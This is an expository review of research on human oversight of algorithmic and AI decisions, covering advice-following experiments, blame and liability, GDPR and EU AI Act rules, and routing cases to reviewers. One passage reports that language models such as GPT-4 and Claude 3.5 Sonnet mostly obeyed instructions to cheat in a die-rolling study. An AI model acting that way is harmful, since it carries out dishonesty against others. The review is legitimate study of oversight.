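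### Expected quality or emotional trust

Customers might follow a banker because they expect better advice, or because relying on a person feels more comfortable. Yang and colleagues use the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that distinguishes persuasion through the content of a message (the central route) from persuasion through cues such as the emotional appeal of its source (the peripheral route). If customers respond to quality, a bank could tell them how accurate its AI is instead of paying for a banker, but customers who respond to comfort may follow a banker even when the advice is poor.

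The researchers included the group that read only about a banker to test whether customers expected two advisers to do better than one. If they did, they should have followed the banker with an AI more often than the banker alone, but they followed the pair 5.4 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Customers therefore don't seem to have valued the combination in itself, but they could still have thought a banker more accurate than an AI.

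Before they learned who would advise them, the online participants estimated that a banker would be right 65% of the time, an AI 69%, and a banker with an AI 76%. If expected accuracy determined how much people rely on an adviser, the bank's customers would have followed the banker alone least, but they followed him at least as often as the banker with an AI. This is the best evidence for Yang and colleagues' explanation, but it depends on the bank customers, whose average age was 45, having similar expectations to the online participants, whose average age was about 33.

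Another of their arguments is weaker. The effect of mentioning a banker barely changed when they adjusted for participants' expectations, which they take as a sign that expectations did not cause it. But participants stated these expectations before the researchers assigned them an adviser at random, so the two groups should have had similar expectations. Adjusting for them would then make little difference whether or not expectations mattered. It would be better to test whether mentioning a banker had a larger effect on people who expected a banker with an AI to be much more accurate than an AI alone.

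The online experiment measured emotional trust directly, in a questionnaire at the end that asked participants how comfortable and content they felt about relying on their adviser. Participants who had been unsure of their first decisions reported more emotional trust in the banker than in the AI, and people who reported more emotional trust followed the advice more often. Yang and colleagues conclude that a banker reassures uncertain people, which makes them follow the advice.

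Several things limit this conclusion. Participants answered the questionnaire after making their decisions, so some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had already decided to follow the advice. The researchers used the questionnaire to test five possible explanations, including disappointment with the adviser's accuracy and a sense of shared responsibility, and found a significant result for only one. If the five tests were independent, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Adding emotional trust to the regression reduced the effect of mentioning a banker from 7.1 to 5.9 points, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

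Among participants with an average level of uncertainty, trust in the adviser's competence, which the researchers call cognitive trust, rose by 0.34 points and emotional trust rose by 0.31. Neither increase was statistically significant. The three questions about competence did not measure one thing consistently, so the researchers dropped one. With a measure this poor, they could easily have missed a real effect of expected quality.

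### Riskier loans

The field experiment offers indirect evidence about how uncertainty affects people's response to human involvement. Mentioning a banker raised agreement by 21.3 points for loans that the adviser rated as high risk or worse, and by 9.4 points for the others. Yang and colleagues argue that people rely more on reassuring cues when a decision is uncertain. They interpret the larger effect on risky loans as a sign of emotional trust.

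Here too, we can learn much about the adviser's effect only from the four loans with identical advice. Both advisers recommended against investing in the two high-risk loans and recommended investing in the two low-risk ones. Comparing risky with safe loans therefore also means comparing warnings with encouragement. A customer may suspect that a banker who recommends a product wants to sell it, but believe her when she advises against it. Customers may also have needed little persuasion to invest in the safe loans, one of which was to an engineer with an income of €300,000.

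In the online experiment, both groups received the same advice on every loan, which allowed a fairer comparison. The effect was 8.9 points on the six riskier loans and 3.7 points on the other four. Both effects are in the same direction, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether customers gained from following the advice

Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs after the advice were 44.92% higher if they had read about a banker with an AI rather than an AI alone. They used the logarithm of each payoff, which gives total losses great weight. On this scale, going from nothing to €100 counts more than five times as much as going from €100 to €231, the highest possible payoff. The estimate also depends mainly on the four loans with identical advice. That advice was always right, so customers who followed it more often on those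 loans were bound to do better.

Across all ten loans and all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 per loan before the advice to €111 after it, partly because both advisers recommended against a loan at 18.25% interest that would have turned €100 into €231. A customer who followed every recommendation would have averaged about €107 per loan with the AI's advice and €111 with the bankers'. Following either adviser still protected customers from most defaults, since each recommended only one of the three borrowers who defaulted. Some customers may prefer that safety to a higher average.

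Suppose mentioning a banker persuades people to switch to the advice in 14 of every 100 cases. Overall, people make four more correct decisions if the advice is right in nine of those 14 cases, but four more mistakes if it is right in only five. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop may lead customers to rely too much on poor advice. Their field experiment can't be used to measure how large this danger is, because the comparison with identical advice contains no wrong recommendations.

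### Human-in-the-loop systems as advisers

Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), by contrast, did not find that people rely more on advice when a human is involved. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* compared advice from algorithms, human experts and human-in-the-loop systems. Participants could revise their judgements after receiving the advice, and in some conditions they also learned how accurate the source was.

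Like the participants in Yang and colleagues' online experiment, participants expected the human-in-the-loop systems to be the most accurate of the three sources of advice, but they did not use advice from these systems more. Information about accuracy increased the use of advice from all three sources, and participants used more accurate sources more often, whatever the type. Participants who thought a given source was more accurate also used it more.

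Both studies found that people don't follow a human-AI combination more just because they expect it to be more accurate, but their results differ on whether human involvement increases reliance at all. One possible reason for the difference is that the bank's customers read about an employee of their own bank, whose pay supposedly gave her a reason to be honest. An abstract human-in-the-loop system may offer much less reassurance. But the online experiment also found an effect with a banker participants didn't know, so the branch setting can't be the whole explanation.

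Cillo and colleagues advise organisations to demonstrate that a human-in-the-loop system is more accurate instead of assuming that people will prefer it. That may be difficult, because experiments have found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. If the reviewed advice is no more accurate, publishing its accuracy honestly gives people no extra reason to follow it. But publishing the AI's own accuracy could lead people to use good advice more, without the cost of a reviewer.

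### A human who withholds an AI's prediction

A human can also decide whether people may see an AI's output. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) studied this in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, with 754 online participants in Britain and the United States. Each participant played a dictator game, deciding how much of £2 to give to a stranger, who could not refuse the division.

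The researchers had trained an algorithm on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments. It used facts such as age, income and religion to predict whether a person would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Some participants saw their prediction before deciding, some did not, and for the rest a "human expert" had decided whether they would see it.

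These experts were three earlier participants who used AI tools at least weekly. Each had tried the algorithm and then chosen whether to make its predictions available. Two approved it and one did not. Participants matched with the third expert read that the expert did not find the tool helpful and had decided not to show them a prediction. The table shows the average share of the money that people gave away, with the last two figures calculated from the researchers' regression.

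| Group | Share given |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 35.8% |
| Prediction shown without an expert's approval | 31.5% |
| Prediction shown after an expert approved it | 31.7% |
| Prediction withheld by an expert | 29.1% |

People who saw a prediction gave about 4 points less than those who did not, and an expert's approval of the prediction made no detectable difference. Gorny and colleagues had expected approval to weaken this reaction, because regulators treat human oversight as a protection against the risks of AI. They suspected that people would resist being predicted because it seemed to threaten their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

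People gave least when an expert had withheld the prediction, significantly less than those in the group with no expert and no prediction. Neither group saw a prediction, so the difference must come from what the first group read about the expert's decision. They may have resented someone else deciding what they could see, or reading that an expert had found the tool unhelpful may have put them in a less generous mood. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

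It also provides little evidence that withholding a prediction is worse than showing it. The two groups differed by 2.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.375). People whose prediction an expert had withheld fell further below the range the AI had predicted for them, but whether that difference was significant depended on the statistical test.

Gorny and colleagues acknowledge that they use "human-in-the-loop" in an unusual sense. Their experts decided once about the tool as a whole and never looked at predictions for individual participants. People may respond differently to a banker who corrects advice. Still, the experiment shows that human involvement in an AI's use doesn't always reassure people.

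### Fairness and acceptance of binding decisions

A government or employer that makes binding decisions may care less about persuading people than about whether they accept the result. Public opposition has ended several uses of algorithms. Britain's education department dropped an algorithm that replaced pupils' exam grades during the pandemic, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021 after a biased fraud-detection algorithm led to false accusations against thousands of families receiving child benefits. Officials might hope that a human reviewer would make such decisions easier to accept.

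One reason to expect this is that people often doubt machines can make subjective judgements. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites earlier work in which people considered human decisions fairer in hiring and employee evaluation because they thought algorithms lacked intuition. This is the basis for its hypothesis that people will consider an algorithmic process fairer if humans are more involved.

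However, evidence about human decisions may not apply to AI recommendations that a human reviews. A job applicant may trust an interviewer who has met her to judge her fairly, but not a manager who spends a minute approving an algorithm's ranking. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) discusses a finding that human oversight alone may not make people consider a decision fairer. It recommends combining oversight with a way for people to contest the result.

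The form of oversight may matter too. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments and surveys, distinguishes people who can intervene at any point in a decision from people who help design a system and then monitor its operation. According to the review, perceptions of fairness probably vary considerably between such arrangements. An agency therefore can't learn which arrangement people would accept by asking only whether they want "human oversight". Its survey would need to describe what the reviewer sees, how long she has, and whether she can change the result.

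Experiencing an algorithm's decision may also have little effect on what people think of algorithms in government. In 2023, researchers recruited more than 1,500 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker got either a $3 task or a less attractive $1 task, and learned whether an algorithm or a member of the personnel team had made the choice. Some tasks included reading experts' comments about the benefits or dangers of AI.

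Several days later, the workers answered a survey about the use of AI in public policy, which appeared to come from a different employer. The researchers found no evidence that workers with an algorithmic boss supported using AI in this way more or less than those with a human one. The type of boss did affect their work, including its quality, the time they spent on it and their willingness to do more. What they had read about AI changed their opinions, even when it contradicted their earlier views.

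The result concerns support for AI in general, so workers may still have considered one kind of boss fairer than the other. Also, no worker had a boss who reviewed an algorithm's choice. To find out whether review makes a binding decision more acceptable, an experimenter would need to add a group with such a boss, give all the groups the same mix of good and bad outcomes, and ask people about the decision they had received.

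## Responsibility, blame and what the law requires

When a bank wrongly refuses a loan or a doctor prescribes the wrong dose, the person affected may want someone to explain the decision, correct it and pay for the harm. Nobody can sue an algorithm, so one argument for human review is that it gives the affected person someone to hold responsible, even if the reviewer's decisions are no more accurate than the algorithm's.

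### What the argument assumes

In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), legal scholars at KU Leuven, discuss the argument that the law needs a person to hold liable. Liability compensates victims and gives people a reason to take care. An AI system can serve neither purpose because it has no legal personhood, has no assets to pay compensation and can't be deterred by a lawsuit. In their example, a doctor who confirms an AI's diagnosis is responsible for the treatment that follows.

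This doesn't show that every decision needs its own reviewer, because a victim may also be able to sue the company that built or used the system. But a reviewer has a personal reason to get the particular case right. This works, and blaming the reviewer is fair, only if several conditions are met.

The reviewer needs the authority to change the output. Staff in Catalan prisons have only some of this authority, because a colleague must approve any change to a RisCanvi rating. She also needs information that could reveal a mistake. Child-protection workers in Colorado could read an allegation that the risk score ignored, but the participants who forecast maths ranks in Zurich saw only what the model had used. She needs time. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment. Finally, she needs a reason to disagree when she thinks the algorithm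 is wrong. A judge who expects criticism only for releasing someone against the algorithm's advice has a reason to follow that advice.

It seems fair to blame a reviewer who has all of this and still approves an obvious mistake. If she is missing any part of it, punishing her will do little to prevent the next mistake, even though the recipient can still find her name on the decision.

### Moral crumple zones

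*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often take the blame for automated systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had no direct gauge for part of the cooling system, and the readings they did have suggested too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

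Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they normally just monitored. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, though Airbus had known the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

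In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

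Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests the operators escaped blame partly because they couldn't see the fault, and partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. Her article is about public blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

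Her examples also differ from most of the human review that researchers have tested in experiments. The pilots had just over four minutes, while a loan officer can often set a difficult file aside until the next day. Her argument applies best to people who supervise a system that rarely fails, or who have too many cases to read properly.

An organisation and its operator can both be to blame, and the law can hold both responsible. A company may design a job that people predictably do badly, and an employee may still do that job carelessly. Elish's cases are a reason to investigate the system before concluding that the person nearest to it is at fault.

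### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021), who also ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on these algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some require that staff can override the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe.

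Green's main legal example is a 2016 ruling, *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and said the score must not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. If the court did not trust COMPAS to do that, he argues, it should have kept the scores out of sentencing.

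Green also thinks oversight rules move blame from the officials who choose an algorithm to the staff who use it. Detroit police once arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed poor investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He was responsible for giving investigators such a system, although an investigator who relies on it alone is careless.

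Green argues that some uses of algorithms may be unjust however accurate they are, so even perfect reviewers would not make them acceptable. For example, if a city shouldn't be using facial recognition to track its residents, careful review of each match only makes the practice easier to defend.

Walter replies in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) that oversight does prevent harm in some places, citing the child-welfare agency whose staff were less likely to follow a tool's scores when they were incorrect. Later results from Dane County and, more tentatively, Colorado also support him. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably is a good reason not to assume oversight will work, but it would be wrong to conclude that every reviewer will fail.

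Green supports his claim about legitimacy with policy documents and individual cases. He doesn't compare the tools governments adopt with and without oversight rules, so we can't tell how many bad tools they would have rejected without those rules. If the Wisconsin court couldn't have relied on judges' discretion, it might have banned COMPAS scores or allowed them with fewer warnings.

### Handing a moral decision to an AI

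Both sides of this debate assume that responsibility affects how people behave. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments with 5,639 participants to test whether people use AI to avoid responsibility. Participants could choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children, or they could delegate the choice. Some participants could leave the choice to an AI, and the rest could leave it to another participant. The researchers paid out one donation in ten.

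In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% of participants left the decision to the AI when they could, and 6.75% left it to another person. In the second, with larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people decided for themselves, but participants delegated to an AI more often than to another person.

The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the donations were real, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7% and delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 versus 2.63 on a five-point scale). Hüholt and Szech conclude that people convince themselves to trust the AI so they can hand it an uncomfortable choice.

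The reasons participants gave in the first experiment support this less clearly. Of the people who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 44% mentioned responsibility. Those who chose the AI may have hidden, even from themselves, a wish to escape responsibility, or they may have meant what they said.

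People who delegated rated their responsibility about three quarters of a point lower than people who made the decision themselves, and the difference was larger when they delegated to an AI. But participants chose whether to delegate, and those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. Nobody in these experiments reviewed an AI's choice before it took effect. An experimenter would need to assign some participants to review the AI's choices to learn whether review preserves a sense of responsibility.

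### Dishonesty through a machine

People may also use an AI to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it. The results were almost the same whether people had to use the machine or chose to.

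| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone can turn a dial towards profit without admitting to herself that she is cheating, which she can't do if she has to write "report a six whenever I roll a one". The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partly dishonest. They found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead.

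In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a machine and some for a person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between those written for machines and those written for people. Language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to cheat as much as possible, while about half the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. Telling the models not to cheat in this specific task reduced their compliance with the instructions to cheat but usually didn't end it. Newer models may refuse more often.

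This is some of the best evidence that a person in the chain can stop misconduct, although the human agents carried out the task themselves instead of checking a machine's work. It also suggests a danger for organisations, because a manager who tells an algorithm to reduce the cost of insurance claims never has to order anyone to reject a valid one. A reviewer who sees the rejected claims might object, if she has the authority and won't lose her job for it.

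### Liability for following or rejecting AI advice

A reviewer's reasons to disagree with an AI depend partly on which mistakes could get her into trouble. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary malpractice case. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

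Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert, whereas American courts often use a jury. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave. The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

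| Participants | Standard dose, following the AI | Standard dose, against the AI | Larger dose, following the AI | Larger dose, against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Each group considered the same dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, though two of the eight differences could easily be due to chance. Among Americans, the AI's recommendation raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in the repeat.

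A doctor who receives a recommendation for standard care therefore has a legal reason to accept it. If she rejects it and the patient is harmed, she will have departed from both the usual treatment and the AI's advice. When the AI recommends something unusual, rejecting it gives her no clear protection. Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting unusual advice as equivalent, but their test treated differences of up to half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points on this scale, as equivalent.

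These results weaken the idea that liability makes reviewers independent. A doctor who suspects that the AI's conventional advice is wrong for her patient may feel safer following it. Tobia and colleagues point out that she should also consider how likely each treatment is to cause harm, because a patient who recovers has no reason to sue. The experiments did not vary this likelihood, since the treatment failed every time. Participants also decided after reading a short description, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors.

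Doctors may worry less about liability once they are familiar with an AI system. According to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with the AI. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software did not have.

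### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European data-protection law treats decisions differently depending on whether a human reviews them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example.

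Organisations may still make such decisions if they need to for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The law thus allows some non-participatory designs, in which a human reviews a case after the recipient complains.

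A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever a score implies. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency gave only general information, arguing that it just supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

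The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision could leave a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the bank usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score. Corrêa and colleagues cite the ruling as one of two in which the Court linked human intervention to fairness.

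The Court set no percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. As with RisCanvi, the agreement rate alone would not show whether a lender does so. A bank could get better evidence by asking loan officers to judge a random sample of applications without the score, then comparing those judgements with decisions made after seeing it.

### What counts as meaningful review

In 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data-protection authorities, issued guidelines on when human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

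Green reads these guidelines, and similar ones from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, as a warning that a decision counts as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation that turned this into a minimum override rate would make a good algorithm's decisions less accurate. Suppose an algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer in 980 of 1,000 cases, and managers tell reviewers to override at least 50. Even reviewers who find all 20 errors must change 30 right answers to wrong ones, which lowers accuracy from 98% to 97%. The authority's wording allows a better approach, in which reviewers influence decisions by checking every case properly and changing only a few.

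The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition. Its TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. To be effective, oversight must have a tangible positive effect, such as preventing harm. The document states that it is not a legal interpretation.

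The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same reviewer. The bankers at the German savings bank would probably pass the Working Party's test, because they judged each loan themselves and could change the network's recommendation. But they did not make the advice more accurate, so they would fail the Supervisor's test if accuracy were the only criterion.

The Supervisor also lists assumptions that organisations should not make, including that operators have the authority to decide, know what to do, can do it and have suitable intentions. It recommends giving operators enough time, training and decent working conditions, and auditing their work. Like Elish, it warns organisations against shifting responsibility to operators when a system fails.

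### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for the people who design and use high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

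Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover several of the conditions for a responsible reviewer. They set no minimum time per case and don't ensure that a reviewer can disagree without harming her career.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The first duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

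Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly supports the aims of human oversight. They criticise how it divides duties between providers and users, and its lack of rules on oversight by organisations as a whole and on how long oversight must last. The Act also doesn't set up a liability system, so a recipient who knows that a company had to appoint an overseer may still need other laws to win compensation.

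Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the automated system. Article 14 does not require anyone to show by experiment that overseers catch errors or improve decisions.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green and Walter both want evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before an organisation relies on them to do so. Green rejects simply removing people and letting algorithms decide, although Walter suggests that he would abandon oversight. He proposes that a government agency first justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, then show that people can oversee it. Researchers would test this first on lay people in a laboratory, where they can try many designs cheaply, and then on the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body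 would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring reviewers afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

Walter, writing while the AI Act was still a draft, wanted human oversight tested in every high-risk use. The simplest tests would compare the results of oversight with the results without intervention. He also wanted to test giving reviewers feedback. In an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, explaining a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average, while feedback on past decisions did both. An article in The Parliament Magazine proposed including randomised trials in the checks that a high-risk system must pass.

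The proposals differ on what should happen after a failed test. Green would keep the algorithm out of the human decision. Walter would stop relying on the reviewer, and says the law should be able to limit or even prohibit oversight that makes things worse. The magazine article proposes not using a system if it has biases that reviewers can't correct. A test that compares the algorithm alone, people alone and the two together would help to choose between these responses, because it would show whether decisions are best without the reviewer or without the algorithm. But a lender that learned its reviewers were reducing accuracy could not simply remove them, because its decisions would then be solely automated and would have to fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

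Such tests can also require many cases. Researchers need roughly 100 errors to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of errors reviewers catch. If the algorithm is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewers would have to check about 5,000 cases, which would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes each. Planting extra errors would save time, but reviewers may then check more carefully than they usually do.

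## Dividing cases between the algorithm and the reviewer

A reviewer who lowers accuracy overall may still raise it on some cases. An organisation can send her only those cases and let the algorithm decide the rest, which also saves her time. It can select her cases by the algorithm's confidence, let her choose them, draw them at random as an audit, or wait for recipients to appeal the decision.

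### Routing by confidence

Many algorithms can attach a score to each answer that indicates how likely it is to be right. In confidence routing, answers with high scores take effect at once and a person decides the rest. An organisation can set this up as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on past cases with known outcomes, and record each answer's score and whether it was right.
2. Check that the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, replace each one with the share of answers at that score that were right.
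3. Have reviewers decide a sample of cases from every level of confidence, under the conditions they would work in.
4. Compare their accuracy with the algorithm's at each level, and set the threshold at the point where review stops being worthwhile.
5. For each new case, let the answer take effect if its score is above the threshold, and otherwise send the case to a reviewer.
6. Repeat the measurements regularly, because the cases, the algorithm and the reviewers all change.

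Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases. It is correct in 70% of the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest and in 95% of the other 800. In both groups, the reviewer overrides 40% of its errors and 5% of its correct answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 least certain cases | 140 | 60 | 24 | 7 | +17 |
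| Other 800 cases | 760 | 40 | 16 | 38 | −22 |
| All 1,000 cases | 900 | 100 | 40 | 45 | −5 |

If she reviews only the 200 uncertain cases, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 917 instead of falling to 895, and she does a fifth of the work. She is equally skilled in both groups, but the AI is wrong often enough for her to meet the override condition only in the uncertain cases.

The gain shrinks if the scores are badly calibrated. If they are too high, 100 of the 200 hard cases might land above the threshold. The reviewer would see only the other 100 and gain about 8 correct decisions instead of 17. If the scores are too low, 400 of the easier cases might reach her as well. She would make 11 fewer correct decisions on those, which would reduce the total gain to 6. Recalibrating would fix both problems, but it can't help if the scores carry no information about which answers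 are right. The 200 cases with the lowest scores are then a random draw, with 180 right answers and 20 errors. She would spoil nine of the right answers and fix eight of the errors, for a net loss of one.

Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors among the 200 uncertain cases and overrides 10% of the right answers, she corrects 12 errors and introduces 14. Review would then reduce accuracy in both groups, and the AI alone would make the most correct decisions. An organisation that measured her performance only on average cases would not notice this.

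### How one threshold can flag 1% or 41% of outputs

Small changes to an AI's setup can determine whether a reviewer sees almost none of the cases or a large share of them. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She compared eight setups, which differed, for example, in whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason first. All eight matched human coders' labels about equally often, in 68.2% to 70.3% of cases. But when she flagged every answer with a score below 0.99, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight setups.

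In the default setup, the rule separated good answers from bad ones fairly well. It flagged 36.0% of answers, and the rest matched the human label 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all answers, so only about 45% of the flagged answers matched. When the model had to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, and the rest matched 68.7% of the time, almost the same as the 68.5% for all answers.

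The low figure may come from how the software extracted the score. It used the probability of a topic code at one point in the model's output, which can fall before the final answer when the reasoning comes first. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a public body could easily make the same mistake and keep believing that a person checks every uncertain output. Comparing the scores with known answers, as in the second step above, would have revealed the problem. Yorke did not test any reviewers, so we don't know how many of the flagged answers they would have corrected.

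Organisations can also look for doubtful cases by asking the model several times and flagging those where its answers differ. All eight setups gave the same label to 908 of the 1,199 questions with complete data. In 191 of these, the shared label differed from the human one, so more than a fifth of the unflagged cases would still have needed review. Some human labels are debatable, however. For example, the coders filed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three of the setups chose social welfare.

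### Letting people choose what to delegate

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared letting people choose which cases to hand over with letting the AI choose. The researchers asked 449 online workers to label 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each, and paid them five cents for each right answer. An image-recognition AI got 77 of the 100 right.

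Some participants worked alone. Others knew how accurate the AI was overall and could hand it any photograph, but did not see its answer. To test what would happen if the AI delegated, the researchers paired it with each of 146 other participants who had labelled every photograph. They used the person's answer wherever the AI's confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

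| Who labels the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can delegate to people | 87.0% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Pairing the AI with a person, by contrast, improved on the AI alone for all but three of the 146 people, and came close to the 89.9% that a perfect choice between human and AI answers would have given. But the researchers calculated the last row afterwards, so none of these people reviewed only the photographs that were difficult for the AI. Someone who does that all day might get tired or get better at it.

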